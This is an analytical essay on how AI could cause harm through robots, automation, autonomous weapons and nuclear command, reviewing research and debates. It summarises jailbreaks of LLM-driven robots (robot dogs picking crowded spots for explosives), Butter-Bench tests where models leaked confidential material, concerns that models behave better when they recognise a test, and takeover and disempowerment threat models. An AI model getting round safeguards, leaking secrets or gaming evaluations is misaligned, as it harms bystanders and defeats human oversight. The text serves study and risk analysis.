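Human refusal is most clearly valuable when a plan needs thousands of people. Alt and colleagues point out that a coup requires soldiers who will support it. If machines did most of the soldiers' work, the number of people who had to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top. A coup is about who rules rather than extinction, and its leader normally wants living subjects. But it illustrates the protection better than a plan that needs only one accomplice, because an AI can search millions of people for a gullible one but cannot easily find an army of them.

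### Robots that people cannot easily stop

Alt and colleagues add several dangers that would remain even if AI could already hire all the help it wanted. One is that physical actions are often irreversible. A developer can restore deleted files from a backup but can't bring back a person killed by a robot. Another is that the harm may come some time after the robot's movement. Their examples are a robot that hands a toddler a knife and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a dangerous compound. Existing safety standards deal mainly with harm on impact, so a robot could meet them while doing either.

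Robots could also alter their own hardware. Unlike software on a distant server, a robot with good hands might remove a force limiter from its own arm or an emergency stop from another robot. This matters because some engineers would like to rely on physical limits when they cannot trust the software. In the extreme case that Alt and colleagues describe, robots would build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves, which today's robots cannot do.

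Switching off a large fleet of robots could be slow, because they move about and people may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to disable them. The Physical AI Safety Institute adds that developers have good reasons to run the AI on the robot itself, since a lost connection could otherwise leave it unable to function mid-task. Kadam and Parsa report a growing number of models with fewer than one billion parameters that run on consumer graphics chips. A robot that carries its own model keeps working when somebody cuts the network, and its owner can alter the model without the developer knowing.

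The connection that lets a developer shut down robots remotely also gives an intruder a way in. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled attacker. Many robots of one type share the same software, so an attacker who found a flaw in it, or took over the service that sends out updates, could send malicious instructions to all of them at once. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the update service and cloud training as a layer that connects a whole fleet to shared models. By contrast, an attacker who needed human guards to cooperate would have to corrupt them one by one, risking exposure each time.

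Vermeer and colleagues compare the hijacked robots to insiders, because they would already be inside the homes and workplaces that the attacker wanted to reach. How much harm results would depend on who controls them:

- An individual might use them to stalk or assault someone, or at worst to cause a single mass-casualty event.
- An organised group might manage several such events.
- A hostile state could wage something like general warfare with them.

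Vermeer and colleagues also consider an AI that becomes the attacker after people lose control of it. They worry most about human-level AI combined with robots that are highly mobile, dexterous and able to run their own models. They still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

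The mass hijacking and the unstoppable fleet partly conflict, because a robot with no connection is hard to reach remotely, whether to switch it off or to hijack it. An attacker would want robots that accept an update and afterwards ignore their owners. Small onboard models would also limit what the fleet could do alone. A model with a few billion parameters can control a robot that folds laundry, but a worldwide campaign would need much better planning, which would have to come from a larger model elsewhere. Defenders could then disrupt the campaign by cutting the robots off from the larger model, even if the individual machines kept moving.

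### Would a robot refuse?

Robots need not remove the human check entirely. An AI trying to use a robot to build a weapon would face the same obstacle if the robot refused as firmly as a decent person would. Chatbots already refuse many dangerous requests, and researchers have tested whether language models still refuse when they control machines.

Barez and US colleagues manipulated a range of AI-controlled robots without hacking their hardware. The robots refused plainly malicious commands, such as an order to hit someone, but their safeguards then failed. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues use such failures to argue that robots need their own safeguards.

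Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the robot experiments to earlier research that Robey and colleagues cite. The experiments closely resemble 2024 tests that Choi describes in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. In those tests, an automated attack got past the robots' safeguards in 100 percent of cases. The researchers could make self-driving systems collide with pedestrians and make robot dogs look for harmful places to detonate bombs. The two accounts probably overlap, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies. The 100 percent figure comes from tests of 2024 models and may not hold for current ones.

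Butter-Bench tested language models on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs had each model choose high-level actions, such as driving to a point on a map or taking a photograph. Each task was part of delivering butter in an office, and each model attempted each one five times. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page.

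| Task | Best score by any model | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average among the models, 40 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 percent and GPT-5 with 30 percent. The people averaged 95 percent. These models are now several generations old, and the 60 percent for route planning was probably due more to luck than skill. The failures are still instructive because some were dangerous without any intent to harm. In one, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge.

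Claude Opus 4.1's photograph of confidential material, mentioned earlier, came from a separate test in which Sharrock and colleagues pressured the models to reveal a document on an open laptop. The Physical AI Safety Institute infers that Claude's training against revealing secrets is shallow and can fail in an unfamiliar setting. Sharrock and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Claude may not have understood the document was confidential. Claude described the screen as an email inbox, which fits their explanation. GPT-5 withheld the image but told the user where the laptop was after the user offered to come and close it. Neither result is strong evidence that a robot would knowingly help with murder.

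Robots also have to judge the scene in front of them, which chatbots can mostly avoid. A chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making to anyone. In Barez's example, a robot pouring from a kettle makes the same movement whether the boiling water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. Feng and colleagues similarly note that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a dangerous movement, so a safeguard that checks only the text would pass it.

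Benchmarks for embodied safety (the safety of AI that acts through a body) are designed to measure this judgement. Alt and colleagues report that models able to identify a risk in the abstract have failed to act safely in concrete situations. On one benchmark, IS-Bench, requiring a model to reason about safety before acting made it safer but considerably less capable. A company might drop such a safeguard if it left robots unable to finish their work. Feng and colleagues want tests in which the robot's actions change the scene and the robot must respond to the change. Alt and colleagues warn that even these tests could be misleading if run in simulation, because an advanced model might recognise the simulation as a test and behave better there than in a real kitchen.

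This evidence bears more on deliberate misuse than on a misaligned AI, because in the experiments a person supplied the harmful aim and the robot's model failed to refuse it. The same weakness would help a misaligned AI that sent instructions to robots running another model. It would make no difference to an AI that controlled the motors itself, because there would be no second model to refuse. The experiments show that current safeguards would be a poor replacement for human conscience. However, people do not always refuse harmful requests either, and none of the experiments tested how often human workers would refuse the same ones.

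### From injury to extinction

The harms in these studies range from a leaked photograph to a bomb in a crowd. Even RAND's worst case is an attack on one country. Vermeer and colleagues mention a vulnerability to US national security, "if not humanity", but the attacks they describe would leave most of the world untouched. A thousand simultaneous attacks on the scale of their Los Angeles port scenario would put about a billion people, or one in eight, at direct risk, and many of them would survive.

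An AI that used robots to kill people directly would need far more of them. If it hijacked ten million, it would have one for every 800 people on Earth. Many would be cars, which cannot climb stairs, or small drones, which cannot carry much. Companies put robots where customers can pay for them, so there would be many in cities and warehouses but perhaps none in remote villages or on small islands. The AI would have to move robots across seas and mountains to reach people who had already been warned.

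The AI would also need control of robots from many manufacturers. A flaw in one company's robots would not give the AI access to its competitors' robots, so it would have to find several flaws and use them at nearly the same time. Otherwise, the owners of other robots would disconnect them after the first attack. Surprise would help for hours or days, but hunting down the last survivors could take years. During that time the robots would need maintenance, which people would presumably stop providing and current robots cannot do.

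A smaller number of robots might contribute to extinction by replacing the laboratory assistants and couriers needed to make or release a weapon, such as a pathogen, that kills without further help from robots. How much this adds to the risk depends on how many people the AI would otherwise need. In the earlier example of helpers who might fail or talk, perfect robots would raise a two-helper plan's chance of success by only ten percentage points. A plan needing 100 helpers had less than a one percent chance, so nearly all of its chance of success could come from using robots instead.

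If the plan required 100 tasks and a robot had a 99 percent chance of completing each, with no second tries, the whole plan would succeed about 37 percent of the time. At the 90 percent that current models reach in good conditions, it would succeed about three times in 100,000, less often than with human helpers. On these numbers, robots would weaken the human check only once they were much more reliable than they are today, and mainly in plans that need many helpers and whose purpose an AI could not hide.

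## The case that automating the physical economy is the main danger

The arguments so far mostly concern deliberate harm by an AI or a person using one. Some researchers expect danger even without an attack. In their view, companies and governments would hand farms, mines, factories and transport to AI for economic gain, until people could neither run these systems nor take back control of them.

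The AI researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit have published different versions of this idea. In Christiano's version, automated systems break down together in a crisis. In Critch's, they keep running but stop supplying what people need to live. In the one by Kulveit and his co-authors, people lose influence because companies and states no longer need their work.

### Failing together in a crisis

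*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual safety. As AI gets better at hitting such targets, companies, police and legislatures that rely on it could produce excellent figures while doing less and less of what people want. People would correct individual problems for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to steer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and it could happen without any AI seeking power.

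The second half of the essay, "going out with a bang", does involve misaligned AI. Some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and they would be hard to spot because doing good work is a way to get more of it. The collapse then happens in stages:

1. Automated systems take over more and more work, and the influence-seeking ones stay useful and look harmless.
2. A few fail badly. An automated company might take the money and run, for example. People deal with these cases one by one, and if they do it well they may never get a larger warning.
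3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failures worsen the shock, which pushes other systems into conditions unlike their training, and those fail too.
5. Frightened people add failures of their own, while the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving as intended.

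Afterwards, people probably could not get rid of the remaining systems. People could protect themselves by depending less on machines beforehand, but Christiano thinks this might be very expensive.

He argues that humans would permanently lose control, and the essay predicts "lots of obvious destruction", but he leaves open whether everyone would die. A commenter complained that the essay's wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. By then, the commenter argued, any army worth having would be robotic, and people could not defeat it. Such an army would be a means of killing everyone, but extinction would then depend on an attack, which this view was not supposed to require.

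### An economy that stops serving people

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, blames competition more than any particular AI. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and anyone can take the lead.

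In Critch's main story, software learns to manage companies, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. He calls this network the "production web". Its companies replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell people plentiful cheap goods. Regulators cannot keep up. In one variant, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Courts offer little help, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices.

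Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Eventually the companies no longer need to please people. They use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch returned to the idea in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), where he called it "industrial dehumanization". He distinguishes a machine economy (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) from a human economy (farming, healthcare and education). The machine economy could grow while the human economy declined.

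He puts the chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems at about 35 percent, and adds another 50 percent for industrial dehumanisation. That leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. Since the 50 percent applies only to futures in which people get past the first danger, his estimate for those futures is even higher:

0.50 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 77 percent

He expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases.

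These figures are personal judgements. Critch supports them mainly with his expectation that 1 to 10 percent of people will accept humanity's replacement by machines and gain power by going along with it, until they die too. He has talked to hundreds of colleagues and thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 percent, would accept extinction for the sake of other goals. Such conversations are weak evidence of what people would do when their own lives were at stake.

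Critch explains in some detail how people would lose control, but he largely assumes that extinction would follow. In 2024 he listed pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes of death, without estimating how quickly any of them would work. Depleting the oxygen supply would be very slow. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tonnes of oxygen, and burning fuel uses up roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the supply would last about 30,000 years, and even at a hundred times that rate it would last about 300. Loss of farmland and fresh water is a more plausible cause of death, because industry already competes with people for both.

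Critch also describes a much faster scenario in which each factory builds five more every day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days (6<sup>10</sup>). Factories like these could cover the world's farmland very quickly, but nothing close to them exists.

### States and companies that no longer need people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence as AI steadily improves, even if no AI seeks power. Machines would become more competitive than people at almost everything people do for one another, including labour, decisions, art and companionship.

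David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained the steps in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The process begins with people losing their jobs. Duvenaud disagrees with economists' common argument that there will always be some work for people at some wage, because hiring people could be more trouble than it was worth, much as companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Letting a human surgeon operate would come to look irresponsible. Investors would then see little point in paying for human education and training.

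Governments would change next. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed those citizens, and because freedom and private property produced growth. A state that got its wealth from machines would lose that reason. Its citizens would also have plenty of time and a strong incentive to campaign for larger state payments, and the state might try to keep them from power. Meanwhile, AI would produce much of the culture that shapes what people want, which could weaken their wish to resist.

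All this could happen even if AI systems faithfully obeyed whoever operated them. The outcome is disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as an existential risk in itself. Duvenaud suggests that society might go further and come to see keeping a "legacy human" alive as a waste, if the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. That would be a motive for withdrawing support from people, but it doesn't show that every person would die. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. Duvenaud uses "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values, so his figure is not comparable with Critch's 85 percent for extinction.

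### Going back to farming by hand

Food is a useful test of these arguments because everyone needs it and producing it takes physical work. In Critch's faster story, robotic farms feed a large share of humanity for free, and people are too pleased to object. Suppose a country automates its whole food supply over a few decades.

| Part of the system | What AI and machines do | Skills that lapse | What manual operation would need |
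|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose crops, seed and planting dates | Judging soil and weather, saving seed | Local knowledge and seed that farmers can replant |
| Field work | Plant, spray and harvest | Driving and repairing machinery, handling animals | Tractors with seats and controls, or a great many hand tools |
| Supplies | Run fertiliser plants, pumps and fuel depots | Operating chemical plants safely | Trained operators, manual valves and electricity |
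| Delivery | Order, store and transport food | Driving, stock-keeping, dispatching | Drivers, vehicles they can steer and a working way to pay |

Each change saves money, and nobody has to decide to make it permanent. It becomes hard to undo once the last experienced farmers retire and manufacturers stop building machines that people can operate. In the interview, Wiblin similarly expects businesses to redesign factories around AI.

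If the automated system stopped, the country would have to live on its stores while people relearned the work. Let the stores hold *S* months of normal consumption, let *r* be the fraction of normal consumption that people need to survive, and let *m* be the fraction that manual farming can produce. If everyone gets just enough, the stores last

*S* ÷ (*r* − *m*) months

With four months of stores, *r* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.2, food would last eight months, which would not be enough if rebuilding took two years. If manual farms could produce half the normal amount, it would last 20 months, and at 70 percent the stores would never run out. Keeping some farmers and old equipment in use could therefore make a large difference.

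Even so, farms producing 20 percent of normal consumption could keep 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent, of the population alive. If the same were true worldwide, about 2.3 billion people would survive. Billions would die, but humanity would continue, because the survivors would still have land, rain and some seed. The collapse that Christiano describes would therefore be unlikely to cause extinction unless something else killed the survivors.

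Critch's version is more dangerous in this respect because the machines keep working. If they covered the farmland with factories and defended it, even people who remembered how to farm would have nowhere to do it. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, the farms could work perfectly while people lost any say over who got the food.

It is less clear why anyone would stop feeding people. Food would cost only a small part of a much richer economy's income if its price stayed the same, but the price might rise. If an automated company could earn far more from solar panels or factories on a field than from crops, farmland would become expensive, and so would food. People who owned land or shares could still afford to eat, at least while somebody enforced their ownership.

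### Could owners and voters stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, asks for concrete cases in which there would be strong incentives to harm people, for example by "no longer making food". It doubts that the incentives would be strong enough, because people would still own the companies. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could take more than half of that income in tax. People would also have time to study a gradual problem and respond to it, with help from powerful AI.

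Competition could work in people's favour too. Companies have to sell to whoever has money, and as long as that is people, they have reason to make things people want. People who used AI to live well would prosper, and others would copy them. According to the critique, most people might still lose power to a small group of owners and officials. But if AI systems did what they were told, that group would probably keep its power, because its few dozen members could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and make a deal. The critique's rough guess is that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Rule by a tiny group would be a disaster for everyone else, but it would be less likely to lead to extinction, because the group's members would presumably intend to stay alive.

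Kulveit answered in the comments that share ownership and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet decline, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The critique's author asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on it completely. One answer, suggested by Duvenaud's account, is that states could still protect property but would have less reason to do so for people they did not need.

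In the 2026 interview, Duvenaud called good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope. He doubts it would be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also forbid ordinary people's AI systems from helping to organise an effective protest. He says it is unclear whether the competitive pressure or the improved ability to coordinate would win in the long run.

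In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the force that drives history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that real societies debate new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. Drawing on a history of warfare, he says that technology makes new actions possible and people decide whether to take them.

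This criticism applies less to the other two versions. Critch's version includes people who demand a shutdown, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform and some states that "really put on the brakes". Both think resistance would fail because the countries that slowed down would fall behind. Whether it would fail depends on how many countries acted together and how early. While people still have the skills and equipment to farm, a government could require some farms to keep human operators. Decades later, shutting down the automated farms might cause famine.

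Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval even before such AI arrives. If that upheaval led to a serious conflict, it would be one of the events that Christiano thinks could make automated systems fail together.

The objections are stronger against the claim that automation would cause extinction than against the claim that it would cause disempowerment. People may unknowingly give up influence in exchange for cheap goods, but almost everyone, including those in charge, wants to go on living. For Critch's account to hold, the minority who accept extinction would have to defeat or outlast everyone else.

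### What robots add to office automation

People might survive even after losing all control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that very advanced AI could keep humanity alive using a trivial share of its resources, so AIs that cared about people even slightly would probably do so. A commenter repeated an analogy from Yudkowsky. The sunlight Earth needs might be no larger a share of such AIs' wealth than a few dollars are of a billionaire's, but billionaires do not usually give strangers a few dollars. Another commenter replied that people do spend money on saving endangered species. The essay's author agreed that the argument works only if AIs care about people at least a little. The companies in Critch's production web might not care at all, since they aim, roughly, to maximise production.

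An economy run by AI could abandon people only if machines did all the essential physical work, including mining, construction, repairs and freight. As long as people did some of it, they could strike, and the economy would stop if it let them starve. As Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI control of physical machines is therefore central to Critch's path to extinction, although that path doesn't require a hostile AI or require anyone to give an AI a weapon.

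Office automation could disempower people much earlier. Critch's first story begins with software that manages human staff, before robots replace them. AI could choose investments, draft laws and run companies while people drove lorries and repaired pipes on its instructions. Most of the damage in Christiano's "whimper" likewise happens in boardrooms, police headquarters and legislatures. On this view, the chance that an AI could manage without connected machines (*q*) might be close to 1 for disempowerment but low for extinction.

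Duvenaud thinks the slow and sudden dangers will probably combine. He expects people to lose influence gradually until much of the military is automated, and then to lose the rest quickly, perhaps in a coup.

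## The case for worrying most about weapons and nuclear command

Armed forces deliberately connect AI to weapons. An AI with harmful goals would not need to hack or bribe anyone to get a weapon that an army had already put under its control. An AI without harmful goals can also kill people by mistake if it controls a weapon. Some researchers therefore worry more about weapons than about household robots or automated factories.

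The argument is that military AI could cause a catastrophe in three ways. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, could kill very large numbers of people. Automated forces on opposing sides could turn a small clash into a major war before anyone could stop them. AI could also cause a nuclear launch, by ordering it or by misleading the people who do.

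### Killing in large numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, on the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt down individual people and kill them with small explosive charges. Russell objects to such weapons mainly because they are scalable. A few people could launch a million autonomous drones, whereas it takes a million soldiers to use a million rifles.

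Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has estimated what an attack might cost. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set out his figures. A mass-produced drone might cost $100, half the drones might succeed, and delivering them might double the cost. Each death would then cost

($100 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = $400

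Killing 100,000 people with drones would cost $40 million, slightly less than one Minuteman III nuclear missile with its warheads. Aguirre also thinks states would be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons, because drones leave buildings standing and could select victims by uniform, language or ethnic group.

Weapons that can attack without an operator already exist. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 types in service, and a UN report suggesting that one kind of drone attacked retreating soldiers in Libya on its own. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have used such drones in a few conflicts but not yet widely.

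On Aguirre's figures, killing all 8 billion people with a 50 percent success rate would require 16 billion drones and cost $3.2 trillion. A large state might raise the money over several years, but manufacturing the drones would be much harder. Maas and colleagues cite a forecast that companies will sell 9.6 million consumer drones in 2030, and at that rate 16 billion would take more than 1,600 years. The success rate would also fall once people knew about the attack and stayed indoors or shot back.

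Maas and colleagues doubt that drones will soon kill even a million people, the threshold they use for a global catastrophe. The tiniest drones lack the power, range and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance, and larger ones are harder to produce in huge numbers. States that want to kill on that scale also have other weapons. A 1969 UN study estimated that causing civilian casualties across a square kilometre cost about $1 with biological weapons, $600 with chemical, $800 with nuclear and $2,000 with conventional ones. Those estimates are very old, but they suggest that an attacker trying to kill everyone would not choose drones to save money.

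Some of this reasoning is out of date. Maas and colleagues relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in a decade. Russia and Ukraine have since built millions of small attack drones, although people steer most of them. On Aguirre's assumptions, two million drones could kill a million people. A catastrophe of that size therefore looks more feasible than it did in 2023, but extinction would still require thousands of times as many drones.

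Alexey Turchin, who studies extinction risks, reaches a similar conclusion in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* He thinks autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk if drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, and the world's militaries favoured swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. Human-level AI would also have to arrive later than cheap manufacturing, presumably because it would otherwise bring greater dangers first. Even then, he thinks swarms alone would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

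Drone swarms might do more damage by carrying something deadlier than explosives, such as a chemical or biological agent, or by attacking nuclear power stations. Maas and colleagues consider these possibilities poorly studied. But an attacker with a biological agent might not need drones.

A force far too small to threaten humanity could still subdue a country. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as possible uses of autonomous weapons. A few people could also use a robot army to seize power, which would disempower everyone else rather than kill them. Aguirre points out that if the weapons in such an army can refuse an order, their commanders may lose control of them, but if they can't, the army lacks the safeguard of soldiers who disobey.

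### Escalation too fast for people

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors are more concerned about automated retaliation. They imagine a war that starts roughly as follows:

1. AI analyses battlefield information faster than officers can, so armies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Leaders fear a surprise attack that would cripple their forces before they could respond. They reluctantly let AI systems retaliate on their own.
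3. One system detects an attack that isn't happening and strikes back immediately.
4. The other side's systems respond to the strike. By the time people work out what started the exchange, it is over.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped reduce the value of shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. Unlike those losses, which were soon reversed, deaths in a war would be permanent. They cite MonsterMind, a program revealed in a 2014 leak, as evidence that governments will accept automatic retaliation. The US National Security Agency designed it to detect cyberattacks and strike back without human involvement.

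The leaders in this scenario know that automation is dangerous. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a leader might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

Better engineering might not solve the problem. Aguirre argues that commanders want their weapons to behave predictably, but that an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. When autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its weapons harder to predict. Commanders might then be unable to foresee how the fight would develop.

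Autonomous weapons might also make wars more common. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces an attacker's casualties, and therefore the political opposition to starting a war. They add that this danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligent AI.

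Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that machines save soldiers' lives. Aguirre responds by comparing expected deaths. Suppose that using machines saves *N* soldiers but raises the chance of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people. The machines cost more lives than they save if the chance rises by more than

*N* ÷ *M*

If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is one billion, the limit is 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war that precisely. The comparison shows how small an added risk would outweigh the benefit, but it can't show that autonomous weapons add that much.

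A flash war fought only with drones and conventional missiles would end when the weapons ran out, leaving most of humanity alive. To threaten extinction, it would probably have to involve nuclear weapons, and analysts disagree about whether even a full nuclear war could kill everyone. People would also have a little time to intervene, since a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents.

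A conventional war could become nuclear if autonomous weapons hit sites that a country needs for its nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that such a strike could provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India carried one out during its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war did not become nuclear, which shows that people can hold back after such an attack, though one case is weak reassurance.

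*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that research on military AI has concentrated on physical weapons and largely ignored AI agents built for cyberwar. These agents could copy themselves and hide in many places across a network, which would make them harder to contain than any physical weapon. A conflict between them could also last much longer than a drone battle, because software does not run out as drones do. But the deaths would come indirectly, through failures of power, water and other services. The paper's recommendations include keeping infrastructure that can work without computers.

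### AI in nuclear command and control

*AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command and control the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Nuclear launch was partly automated before modern AI. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which officials could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with only a few people involved.

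People who argue for keeping humans involved in nuclear command usually cite an incident in September 1983, when Soviet early-warning computers indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be false and did not report it as a real attack. He was right, and a system that retaliated automatically might have started a nuclear war.

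Petrov had good reason to be suspicious, because even a very accurate warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a system always detects a real attack, that one comes on one day in a million, and that the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1 percent

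An officer who correctly dismisses nine out of ten false alarms makes an accidental launch ten times less likely, but one who accepts every alarm provides no protection, even though the decision still formally belongs to a person. Kimball thinks leaders under stress are vulnerable to excessive trust in a machine's judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. He also expects AI to give them less time to think, and to present lists of military options that omit more imaginative ways to resolve a crisis.

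Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war:

- AI could authorise a launch or choose the targets.
- It could speed up a conflict, so that leaders had to decide in a hurry.
- It could fail in a supporting system, such as the power grid or an intelligence database.
- People could use it to spread false information that misled leaders about an attack.
- It could help hackers break into nuclear command and control.
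- Its use elsewhere in the armed forces could upset the balance between nuclear states.

AI would directly control nuclear weapons only if it authorised a launch or chose the targets. In the other cases people would still decide, but AI would make a bad decision more likely. Keeping AI away from the launch order would therefore leave several dangers in place. It would still be worthwhile, because a person who can refuse to launch may catch errors that arise in any of the other cases.

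Few states seem interested in fully automating nuclear launch, according to Maas and colleagues, although some American defence commentators have called for an AI-supported "Dead Hand". AI advice is a more immediate concern. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) acknowledges that AI can speed up decisions and improve warning and targeting, but says that AI also introduces new weaknesses and uncertainties that could make accidental escalation more likely.

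AI could also reduce some nuclear risks. Herbert Lin's *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) describes possible benefits in planning, in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and in nuclear surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under proper control. Lin wants states to keep human judgement in critical decisions and to prioritise avoiding catastrophe. An error by an AI that interprets missile warnings would be far more dangerous than an error by one that schedules repairs, though both belong to nuclear command and control.

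### Language models in nuclear war games

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which two players led rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of an enemy first strike.

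On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

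The results below distinguish tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on a battlefield, from strategic ones, which would strike the enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 times, counting each game it played against itself as two.

| Furthest steps taken | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
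| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 14 percent figure for GPT-5.2 represents two games, and in both a simulated accident turned a lesser action into all-out war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. No model ever chose one of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

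A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The experiment varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

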